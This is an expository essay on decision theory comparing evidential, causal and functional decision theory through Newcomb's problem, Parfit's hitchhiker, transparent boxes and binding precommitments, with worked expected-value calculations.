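# Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and related cases: how decision theories differ over ratification and precommitment

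## Newcomb's problem and the two standard rules of choice

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she does not know everything that bears on the result. In most of its problems, the unknowns have nothing to do with her choice, as when she decides whether to take an umbrella without knowing if it will rain. In a smaller family of problems, a predictor forecasts her choice and uses that forecast to fix part of the outcome before she acts. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver expects the traveller to pay once safe in town. In XOR blackmail, an honest predictor sends a letter that gets money from people who treat paying as good news about their own affairs. The model for all such cases is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published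 in 1969. The two standard rules of choice, evidential and causal decision theory, give opposite answers to it.

### Expected utility and evidence

In a decision problem, an agent chooses between acts, such as studying for an exam or not, without knowing which of several possible states of the world is actual, such as whether she passes or fails. An act and a state together determine an outcome, such as passing after a dull week. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much she wants it. Writers on predictor cases usually measure utility in dollars and treat every dollar as worth the same, so $2,000 is exactly twice as good as $1,000.

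An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Choosing the weights is the hard part. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student choosing between studying and having fun. She rates passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Since fun makes the outcome better whether she passes or fails, she concludes that she should not study. But studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. The expected utility of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

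The 90% is the conditional probability that she passes given that she studies, written Pr(pass | study). It equals the probability that she both studies and passes, divided by the probability that she studies. Here it reflects an influence, since studying helps her pass, but conditional probabilities don't always reflect one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next but doesn't cause it.

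Suppose a bag holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and an agent draws one without looking and tosses it twice. Before any toss, the probability that the second toss lands heads is 3/4. If she sees the first toss land heads, she updates by replacing 3/4 with 5/6, the probability conditional on what she observed. Now suppose she inspects the coin and finds that it is the fair one. The probability of heads on the second toss is then 1/2. The coin's type screens off the first toss from the second, meaning that once she knows the type, the first toss gives no further evidence about the second.

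### The two rules

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of taking the act with the best expected outcome conditional on its being taken. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of taking the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both in one notation. K stands for the facts that the act A cannot influence, C for the facts that it can, and u for utility:

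```
EDT:   V(A) = Σ_K  Pr(K | A)  Σ_C  Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)
CDT:   U(A) = Σ_K  Pr(K)      Σ_C  Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)
```

The formulas differ only in the weight they give each K. EDT uses the probability of K given the act, and CDT uses its unconditional probability. The student's exam result falls under C rather than K because her studying affects it, so both rules use the 90% and the 20%, and she studies under either. The rules can disagree only when the act is evidence about something it does not influence.

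Isaacs and Levinstein present a rationale for each weighting. If you want to know how well you would do by performing A, it seems you should look only at the worlds in which you perform A, and in those worlds the probability of K is Pr(K | A). On the other hand, A cannot affect K, so it seems odd to let A change the weight on K. The philosopher David Lewis took the second view in 1981 and accused EDT of "managing the news", that is, of choosing acts for what they indicate rather than for what they cause.

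CDT has several other formulations. Some use the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to take one box, the box would be full", and Lewis's uses hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend on her acts. They give the same recommendation in Newcomb's problem, so this section leaves their differences aside.

### Newcomb's problem

Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted she would take only that box, and left box B empty otherwise. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B.

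| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following EDT calculates expected value using the probability that box B is full given each choice. If she takes only box B, that probability is 0.99 and her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, the probability is 0.01 and her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only box B.

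CDT treats the contents of box B as a K, a state that the agent's choice can't affect. Let p be her probability that the box is full. Taking only box B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she can choose it without working out what p is. Taking both boxes is said to dominate taking one, because it gives a better outcome whether box B is full or empty.

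The two rules conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls the predictor's accuracy R and compares the expected payoffs of the two choices under EDT. One-boxing wins when R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, or R > 0.5005. Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy. Neal suspects that he was wrong about people, and EDT favours one-boxing at that accuracy, with an expected $600,000 against $401,000.

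The case depends on the agent's ignorance. Neal requires that nothing she knows shift her probability that the prediction is correct, given the act she chooses. To show what goes wrong without this condition, he uses a story from Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle with a 99% record asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can infer that box B is empty before she decides. Her knowledge of how the oracle works screens off her choice from the prediction, so an agent who follows EDT also takes both boxes, since $1,000 is better than nothing. EDT favours one box only if the choice is still evidence of the prediction after the agent has taken account of everything else she knows.

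Two-boxers can argue their case without formulas. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a friend who helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in box B and will signal which choice pays more. The friend signals "both" whether box B is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice without looking at the signal. It is hard to see why she should ignore advice she knows to be right. One-boxers mostly reply that people who take one box end up richer, which raises the separate question of whether payoffs can settle which rule is rational.

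Neal's own answer depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns among people, he thinks taking both boxes is clearly rational. He argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, as a functionalist view of the mind implies, then someone facing the boxes cannot tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. The simulated choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT also favours taking one box in that version. This argument relies on a contested view of consciousness. It also changes the case, because the agent can no longer be sure that her choice comes too late to affect what is in the box. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and his paper is unlikely to settle the question.

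### The smoking lesion

Because opinion on Newcomb's problem is so evenly divided, critics of EDT have looked for a case where its advice is plainly bad, usually the smoking lesion. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under CDT she smokes, because smoking cannot give her the lesion. Under EDT she apparently abstains, because smoking is evidence that she has it. If smoking raises her probability of having the lesion by just over a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss outweighs the $1,000. But the story gives only a correlation across a population, and EDT's advice depends on the correlation that remains for this agent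 after everything she knows about herself. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, and she can tell whether she has the desire, the act may add no evidence at all (the "tickle defence"), and then she smokes under EDT too. If it works by interfering with her reasoning, it is unclear what she is free to choose, and a commenter in the forum discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* observes that people do not even agree on what the scenario is. For these reasons many now regard the case as badly posed, though not everyone does. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats it as ordinary confounding, in which a common cause produces a correlation, and calls it relatively uncontroversial. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* tries to repair the case by stipulating that the gene makes the desire to smoke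 irresistible and that the agent cannot tell by introspection whether she has it. Abstaining is then strong evidence that she lacks the gene, so EDT favours it, although the post expresses some doubt that the repaired story is coherent.

### What the disagreement is about

Newcomb's problem raises the question of which formula to use, and later cases raise others, including what a rule of choice should assess. EDT and CDT as stated above assess acts. One could instead assess policies, where a policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. "Take the umbrella if it is cloudy, leave it if it is clear" is a policy, and with two possible observations and two acts there are four such policies. The distinction makes no difference when the boxes are opaque, since the agent sees nothing relevant before she chooses. It matters when she learns something first, as in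 the version of Newcomb's problem with see-through boxes, because a predictor can respond to what she would do on an observation that she may never make.

Causal theorists can accept part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a position that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before any prediction is made, but still irrational to take one box when choosing. Much of the dispute is about whether it makes sense to judge the disposition and the act separately, or whether doing so concedes a flaw in causal decision theory.

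It also matters whether the agent assesses her options before or after observing. Both formulas use her current probabilities, updated on whatever she has seen. If she peeks and finds box B full, the probability that it is full is 1 whichever act she takes, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. But under her earlier probabilities, a policy of leaving the $1,000 behind even after seeing that box B is full might have looked much better, because the predictor would have been more likely to fill the box.

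CDT and EDT also differ in what they hold fixed when evaluating an act. CDT holds fixed everything that the act does not cause, including both the prediction and the lesion. EDT lets either one vary with the act unless the agent's knowledge screens it off. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which lets an accurate prediction vary with the decision but holds the lesion fixed.

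Philosophers who keep to EDT or CDT have mostly left the formulas unchanged and supplemented them with ratification or binding precommitment. Ratification requires an agent to choose only a ratifiable option, one that still looks at least as good as every other supposing she has decided on it. A binding precommitment is a step the agent takes in advance that makes it impossible to act otherwise later, or penalizes doing so heavily enough to deter her.

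## Parfit's hitchhiker

EDT and CDT agree in Parfit's hitchhiker, unlike in Newcomb's problem, and an agent who follows either theory will probably die in the desert. Parfit first described the case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that has no numbers and mentions neither theory.

### The man who cannot lie

Parfit was examining the self-interest theory, S, which says that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his life go as well as possible for him. Parfit calls someone "never self-denying" if he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and asks whether it is good for you to be like that. When someone pursues his own interests badly, like a thief who keeps getting caught, Parfit blames the person and not the theory. He wanted cases in which someone makes no such mistakes and still does worse than he would have with a different disposition.

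Parfit's first example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. If she cared less, she would avoid the depressions, but the work would bore her, and that would be worse. The example assumes that happiness is what makes a life go well. If what counts is instead getting what you most want, Kate may be doing fine, since she most wants to write good books. Parfit offers the desert story to readers who think so.

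A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he stops the only other driver nearby. He can't pay for a rescue on the spot, so he promises a large reward once they reach his home. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He also knows that he never does what would be worse for him. Handing over the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he won't do it. The driver can tell, and drives away. The man would have been better off if he had been trustworthy, that is, disposed to keep his promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

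The man would benefit from deciding, there in the desert, to keep his promise. Parfit argues that he can't, because you can't decide to do something that you know you won't do. To make that decision, the man would have to believe that he will later act against his own interests. Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true, and if it were true, he would no longer be someone who is never self-denying.

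Parfit calls S "indirectly self-defeating" for such people, because being never self-denying makes their lives go worse by S's own standard. He denies that this refutes S. Under S, the man has most reason to do whatever will make his life go best, which includes making himself trustworthy if he can. If he could change but doesn't, the result counts against S no more than a patient's death counts against a doctor whose advice to move to a healthier climate the patient ignored. *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (Adams 1989) summarizes Parfit's wider argument that S, consequentialism and common-sense morality are all self-defeating in some way, but that only common-sense morality fails in its own terms.

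Under S, it is rational to make yourself someone who will pay, even though paying is irrational once you are home. So Parfit did not use the story to argue that paying is rational.

### Choosing in town

Later writers kept the desert but asked instead what a rational agent does after the rescue. The wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, by Academian and Heighn, quotes an early version by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the driver wants $100 from a cash machine. Both parties are perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is very good at reading people's faces. Yudkowsky's own 2016 entry, also titled *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, raises the price to $1,000 and has the driver explain that he doesn't want the trouble of going to a small claims court. Yudkowsky likes the case because the driver has an ordinary motive for wanting to know whether he will be paid, whereas Newcomb's predictor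 hands out fortunes for no stated reason.

Most discussions now use Yudkowsky and Soares's numbers. Dying in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. The fee is $1,000, and she can pay it only after they reach town. The driver cannot enforce payment, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once he has driven her to town, should she go to the cash machine and pay him?

The case needs some further conditions to be a good test of decision theories. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling how another person decides with judging her by her reputation, which is a fair comparison for the driver's side of the case. But if other people would hear about a refusal, the traveller has an ordinary causal reason to pay, since she may want another ride someday. The case must therefore stipulate that nobody else ever finds out, that she and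 the driver never meet again, and that she cares only about her life and her money.

Under CDT, the rescue is one of the facts K that her act can't influence, because it has already happened. Paying would cost her $1,000 and bring about nothing she wants, so she refuses.

An agent following EDT could be expected to do better, since she takes one box in Newcomb's problem on the ground that her choice is evidence about the prediction. In town, however, she already knows what the driver did:

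```
Pr(rescue | pay, in town) = Pr(rescue | refuse, in town) = 1

V(pay)    = −$1,000
V(refuse) =  $0
```

Paying does not cause the rescue, and once the hitchhiker knows she is in town, paying gives her no further evidence that she was rescued. If she imagines refusing, she should conclude that the driver misjudged her, which he does 1% of the time, not that she is still in the desert. She therefore refuses under both causal and evidential decision theory.

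When the driver asks his question in the desert, the traveller can already work out that she will refuse to pay once she reaches town, so she can't honestly say that she will pay. If she says it anyway, there is a 99% chance that the driver will catch the lie and leave her there. Yudkowsky and Soares, citing Hintze (2014), add that either kind of agent would do better if she could bind herself to pay.

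### The two policies in numbers

In town the traveller compares two acts. We can also compare two policies, "pay if I reach town" and "refuse if I reach town", evaluated before the driver decides. Suppose the driver judges each kind of traveller correctly 99% of the time.

A traveller whose policy is to pay reaches town with probability 0.99 and pays $1,000. With probability 0.01 the driver misjudges her and she dies, which counts as a loss of $1,000,000. Her expected result is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. A traveller whose policy is to refuse gets a free ride with probability 0.01 and dies with probability 0.99, so her expected result is −$990,000. Paying is the better policy by $979,010.

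The driver doesn't have to be anywhere near this good. If he is right with probability R about both kinds of traveller, paying is the better policy when

```
−$1,000 · R − $1,000,000 · (1 − R)  >  −$1,000,000 · R

R  >  1,000,000 / 1,999,000  ≈  0.50025
```

An accuracy of 50.03% is therefore enough. Yudkowsky makes the same point without algebra, arguing that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces still poses the problem, provided that the change in your chance of survival is worth more to you than $1,000. The required accuracy rises with the fee, to more than two-thirds at $500,000. At $1,000,000, no accuracy would make paying the better policy.

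The driver also doesn't need to be equally good at judging payers and refusers. Let a be a payer's chance of getting the ride and b a refuser's. Paying is the better policy whenever a is more than about 1.001 times b. If the driver picks up everybody, a equals b, and the paying policy just loses $1,000.

This arithmetic does not persuade the traveller to pay once she is in town. She accepts every figure but points out that she is no longer choosing between a 99% and a 1% chance of rescue. Whether she could still rationally pay, with nothing forcing her to, is a separate question, though functional decision theory recommends that she pay.

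### What the driver detects

The driver in these versions sometimes detects lies and sometimes predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares use the first description when they set up the case and the second when they compare it with Newcomb's problem. These are different abilities, and the calculations above apply only to prediction.

Suppose the driver detects only whether the traveller is sincere when she speaks. A traveller who sincerely but wrongly believes that she will pay then gets the ride 99% of the time. Once in town, she reconsiders and keeps her money. Her expected loss is $10,000, all from the 1% chance that the driver mistakes her for a liar. That is $990 less than the expected loss of someone who really pays, so with this driver it is best to be self-deceived. A traveller who would pay but doubts it may be unable to say yes sincerely, and so gets left behind.

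Assumptions about self-knowledge close this gap. Parfit stipulates that the man wouldn't believe he was trustworthy unless he was. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that their agents are smart enough to know what they will do in town. Yudkowsky has the driver ask follow-up questions, such as whether the hitchhiker has really thought it through, or is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will think another in the city. If she knows herself well enough, her sincerity is a reliable sign of what she will do later, so a driver who can detect lies can also predict her act.

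Suppose instead that the driver forecasts whether the traveller will pay. Her promise and her sincerity then no longer matter, and he could make his forecast while she was unconscious. If he leaves her in the desert, she never gets to pay or refuse, so he must be forecasting what she would do if she reached town. Nobody can therefore check his accuracy just by watching him work, because a traveller who would have paid but was abandoned never gets the chance to prove him wrong. The share of rescued travellers who pay is a poor guide too. If only one traveller in a hundred would pay, and the driver is right 99% of the time about both those who would pay and those who wouldn't, half of the people he rescues will refuse. The 99% has to mean the chance of a correct judgement given the traveller's policy.

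A driver might also be able to detect the hitchhiker's whole policy, meaning what she would do after every observation she could make. This adds nothing in Parfit's hitchhiker, because she has a choice to make only after observing that she is safely in town. If she also had a choice after some other observation, a predictor could reward or penalize what she would do there, as can happen in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

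The kind of ability the driver has doesn't change what CDT or EDT recommends in town, because the driver has already used it by then. It does affect how much a hitchhiker loses by being disposed to refuse payment, and whether self-deception could get them the ride.

### Newcomb's problem with see-through boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether box B is full before choosing. The predictor filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The question is whether an agent who sees two full boxes should take both.

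CDT recommends taking both, as it did when box B was opaque. In *Why Aincha Rich*, David Lewis defended taking both boxes in the original problem on the grounds that, whether or not the million is already there, we have no choice between taking it and leaving it. That reason still holds when the agent can see into the box. EDT, however, switches from one box to two once she knows that box B is full, which is how the hitchhiker reasons in town. An odd result, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, is that an agent following EDT would pay for a blindfold. Without seeing into box B, she would face the original problem, where she takes one box and very probably gets the million.

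Yudkowsky and Soares claim that taking only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. Setting out the payoffs makes this easy to check.

| Hitchhiker | Payoff | See-through boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| In town, refuses | $0 | Box B full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| In town, pays | −$1,000 | Box B full, takes only box B | $1,000,000 |
| Still in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Box B empty, takes both | $1,000 |
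| No counterpart | | Box B empty, takes only box B | $0 |

In the first three rows, the payoff with the boxes is $1,001,000 higher than in the hitchhiker case. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change how expected values compare, so the two cases match exactly in those rows.

The last row has no counterpart in the hitchhiker case, because a traveller whom the driver has abandoned has no choice to make, unlike an agent who finds box B empty. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* therefore counts four policies where the opaque version has two. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box on seeing box B full and both on seeing it empty is worth $990,010. Taking one box whatever she sees is worth $990,000, and taking both whatever she sees is worth $11,000. The perverse policy of taking both when box B is full and one when it is empty is worth $10,010. The best policy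 beats always taking both by $979,010, the same margin by which paying beats refusing in the hitchhiker case. So the equivalence holds if we assume that anyone who finds box B empty will at least take the $1,000, which seems a safe assumption.

It also depends on how the predictor's rule is worded. If she fills box B when she predicts that the agent will take one box, without specifying what the agent sees, she cannot correctly predict what an agent with the perverse policy will do. That agent takes both boxes when box B is full and only one when it is empty, so either prediction turns out to be false. The version in the table avoids this because its rule depends only on what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full.

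The predictor must also be fallible. *Open Box Newcomb's Problem* points out that a perfect predictor makes the problem trivial if we read it literally, because an agent who really sees the million must take one box and has nothing to decide. (The paper takes this as a reason to reinterpret the case, for instance by allowing that the agent who sees the million may be a simulation.) A perfect driver would raise the same difficulty. No one who would refuse to pay would ever reach town, so EDT would have to condition on an event with probability zero. If the driver is 99% accurate, refusing in town is unlikely but possible, and EDT can compare it with paying.

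### Promises and gratitude

If the two cases are equivalent, it is strange that people respond to them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares think that many people would call it rational to pay the driver, and that the most common view of the see-through boxes is that one should take both. One explanation they suggest is that the most vivid image is death in the desert in the first case and the money in the box in the second. Another is that the hitchhiker case has moral overtones, since a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions which shift so easily with the framing are hard to trust.

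The difference between Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem is more than a framing effect such as vividness, because refusing to pay the driver breaks a promise. Suppose that keeping her word to her rescuer is worth g dollars to the traveller. Paying is then worth g − $1,000 and refusing is worth $0, so if g is above $1,000 she pays under both CDT and EDT. The driver can see that she will pay, and so rescues her. In Newcomb's problem there is no promise and no rescuer, so g is zero and she takes both boxes. Someone with ordinary scruples can therefore consistently pay the driver and take both boxes.

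In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that it is rational to take both boxes when they are see-through, because doing so guarantees you $1,000 more. He grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. To succeed in a world like ours, he would design an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would cooperate in many of the situations where a selfish agent does badly. It would still take both boxes, but he considers this a minor drawback because Newcomb's problem practically never comes up.

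Yudkowsky anticipates the point about promises. In a footnote he grants that you would keep your word because you are honest, and then asks whether you would still survive if you were an ideal selfish agent. That is the right question for a test of decision theories, but people may not keep to the stipulation when they react to the story. It is hard to imagine a perfectly selfish person who owes her life to a stranger without thinking that she ought to be grateful.

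Varying the story can show what the intuition responds to. Suppose the driver rescues everyone he meets, without judging anybody, and the traveller promises him $1,000 on the way. Her policy now makes no difference to whether she lives, so a selfish agent has nothing to gain from being disposed to pay. Most people would presumably still say that she should pay. Now suppose instead that an automatic vehicle scans the traveller while she is unconscious, and carries her to town only if it predicts that she will burn $1,000 in a furnace there. The payoffs are the same as in the original, but she has made no promise and there is nobody to thank or cheat. Far fewer people would probably tell her to burn the money. If so, the common verdict on the hitchhiker comes mostly from the promise and the debt, and it gives little support to the idea that a selfish agent should pay.

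There is some evidence on the other side. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes teaching the original Newcomb problem to undergraduates. Few of the students who took one box were following EDT. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there, and after some discussion many of them agreed that this also supports taking one box when the boxes are see-through. No promise was involved. This was a single class of students who already favoured one box, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is. But it suggests that some people are responding to the structure of prediction and reward, and not only to social norms such as keeping a promise.

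A commenter on that post argues that in the hitchhiker case, the honourable choice is also the one that lets you survive, the one you would want to have bound yourself to make, and the one an agent following functional decision theory would make. The commenter thinks this is by design, since the theory is partly meant to formalize cooperation that is both moral and successful. Another commenter wonders how much of the case for the theory depends on simplistic assumptions about utility. This commenter concedes that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people wanted only money, pleasure or fewer years in prison, but says that real people also care about integrity, reputation and doing the right thing.

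According to *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, our ancestors repeatedly faced situations like the hitchhiker's, which selected for minds that can carry out an act even after it can no longer benefit them. Such acts feel to us like "something we should do". On this hypothesis, the sense of obligation comes from many generations of being judged by others, which would also help explain why the transparent version of Newcomb's problem doesn't provoke it. A causal decision theorist can accept this account of where the feeling comes from. She will add that evolution has given us a concern for keeping promises, and that an agent without that concern still has no reason to pay once in town.

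## Binding oneself in advance

A selfish traveller has no reason to pay once she is in town, but she could still survive if she arranged, before the driver judged her, to ensure that she would pay. She might order her bank to send him $1,000 on her arrival, with no way to cancel. Or she might leave $2,000 with a lawyer who will give it away if she refuses. Both are binding precommitments, steps taken in advance that either remove the option of refusing or make it worse for her than paying. The bank order removes the option, while the deposit means that refusing would save her $1,000 but lose her $2,000, so she pays under both CDT and EDT. A deposit of less than $1,000 would not work, because she would lose less by forfeiting it than by paying the driver.

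Schwarz uses a narrower notion of binding, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), on which your future self becomes an automaton that executes the plan and no longer decides anything. The bank order fits this description, but the deposit doesn't, because the traveller still makes a decision in town. Schwarz can therefore hold that nobody can rationally decide to take one box in Newcomb's problem, while granting that a rational agent who bound herself earlier may end up taking one.

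### Promises, intentions and changed preferences

A promise alone does not bind the traveller. It leaves her options and payoffs unchanged unless she cares about keeping her word or a court will enforce it.

An intention is weaker still, since she can drop it without wronging anyone. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. According to the paper, both problems illustrate that you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. Signing a contract to pay two million dollars if you don't drink would give you a reason to drink, because it changes the consequences of not drinking.

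A traveller can also change what she wants. If she makes herself value keeping her word at more than $1,000, she pays willingly, whereas a traveller who has left a deposit would still prefer to get it back without paying the fee. The driver rescues both, but only the traveller with the deposit has bound herself.

The modern study of precommitment began with two 1956 papers by economists. In "An Essay on Bargaining", Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up some of his own options. A general who burns the bridges behind his army gains in this way, because the enemy can see that he will not retreat. In the other paper, Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences shift over time and who therefore want to restrict their later choices. He compared them to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

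In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky distinguishes binding yourself to influence another party from binding yourself to guard against your preferences reversing. The hitchhiker has the first kind of reason to bind herself, since she wants the same things in the desert and in town.

### What a binding is worth

Suppose that, before the driver judges the traveller, someone offers to bind her to pay. Under either theory she will refuse to pay in town unless she is bound, so the binding is worth $979,010, the amount by which a policy of paying beats one of refusing.

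In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who binds herself to taking one box before the prediction raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, a gain of $979,000. Binding is worth $10 more to the hitchhiker because a traveller whom the driver abandons doesn't pay the fee, whereas the agent bound to one box gives up $1,000 even in the one case in a hundred where box B is empty.

For a predictor who is right with probability R, whichever way the agent will act, the two values are:

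```
Hitchhiker:  (2R − 1) · $1,000,000  −  R · $1,000
Newcomb:     (2R − 1) · $1,000,000  −  $1,000
```

Even at 60% accuracy, the bindings are worth $199,400 and $199,000.

In the desert, an agent following EDT would pay as much for a binding as the CDT agent. In the standard Newcomb problem she would pay nothing, because she is going to take one box anyway. She would pay for a binding if she expected to see inside box B before choosing, since she would then take both boxes whatever she saw. The table gives the most that each agent would pay. A negative figure means that the agent would pay that much to avoid the binding.

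| Binding and when it takes effect | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| To pay the driver, before he judges her | $979,010 | $979,010 |
| To pay the driver, once she is in town | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| To take one box, before the prediction, box B opaque | $979,000 | $0 |
| To take one box, after the prediction, box B opaque | −$1,000 | $0 |
| To take one box, after the prediction, just before she sees into box B | −$1,000 | $979,000 |

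The last EDT figure assumes that the predictor foresees whether she will bind herself as accurately as it foresees her choice of boxes.

These prices are also calculated for an agent who knows which problem is coming. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that precommitment takes foresight and planning and can use up resources. A woman who thinks she has one chance in a million of meeting such a driver should pay at most 98 cents to precommit.

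An agent may not know whether binding herself would help. Schwarz imagines a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people the demon thinks would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon. If the demon is right 99% of the time, someone disposed to take both boxes in the original problem expects $991,000 from this encounter, and someone bound to take one expects $11,000. So an agent who binds herself long in advance gains $979,000 on average if she meets Newcomb's predictor and loses $980,000 on average if she meets the demon. Schwarz sees no reason to think she is more likely to meet one than the other. A commenter on his post replies that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while such demons are rare. That seems right about everyday life, but it supports being trustworthy more than it supports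 being disposed to take one box.

One might also conclude from the large sums in the table that CDT and EDT are not to blame for the hitchhiker's death, since she lacked only a way to bind herself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in a similar way for cases involving infinitely many choices. In one, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many slices, and God will expel her from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Each slice is pleasant and cannot by itself make the number infinite, so she has a reason to eat each one, but if she eats them all she is expelled. Their principle is that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if the rule leads to it only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

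Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. The principle would certainly excuse both theories in the desert case. I doubt this is much of a defence, because a rule of choice is supposed to advise people on the options they have, and the traveller has no bank order or lawyer.

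### Before and after the prediction

The value of a binding to a CDT agent depends on whether accepting it can still influence the prediction. If the predictor has not yet studied her, accepting affects what the predictor will find, so the prediction belongs among the facts C that the act can influence. Box B will be full with probability 0.99 if she accepts and 0.01 if she declines, which makes the binding worth $979,000 to her. Once the predictor has finished, the prediction belongs among the facts K that she holds fixed. Accepting the same binding would then cost her $1,000 whether box B is full or empty, so she declines.

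The deadline is the moment when the predictor finishes gathering information, which may come well before any money goes into a box. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages at this point. In the first, you can still influence whether the million is there, and you should commit to taking one box. In the second, you should take both.

An agent who isn't sure whether the predictor has already studied her should usually bind herself. If q is her probability that it hasn't, binding has an expected value of q × $979,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000, which is positive whenever q is more than about 1 in 980.

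Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show the same dependence on timing with a computer program that plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, without communicating. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A programmer who edits the code before copying it changes both players, so under CDT she should make the program cooperate, since 2 is better than 1. If she edits one player after the copying, she cannot affect the other, so under CDT she should make that player defect, which gets it 1 more than cooperating would, whatever the other does. Soares and Fallenstein agree with both edits, but they object that an unedited program following CDT defects against an opponent that is bound to make the same choice.

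Suppose that an agent who follows CDT rewrites her own decision rule on Monday. One predictor studied her on Sunday and another will study her on Tuesday. On Friday, each offers her a pair of boxes. Under her new rule, she takes both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second, even if she knows that they are equally accurate. The Sunday predictor will very probably have foreseen this rule and left box B empty.

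This can cost the agent far more than a thousand dollars. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher has obtained the source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. The system can rewrite itself to refuse after he has the code but before he decides. If it follows CDT, it reasons that he will rely on the old code, which it can no longer change. If the virus came, having rewritten itself would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. So it doesn't rewrite itself, and the researcher, who predicts this, releases the virus and is paid. If the system could have acted before he obtained the code, it would have bound itself to refuse.

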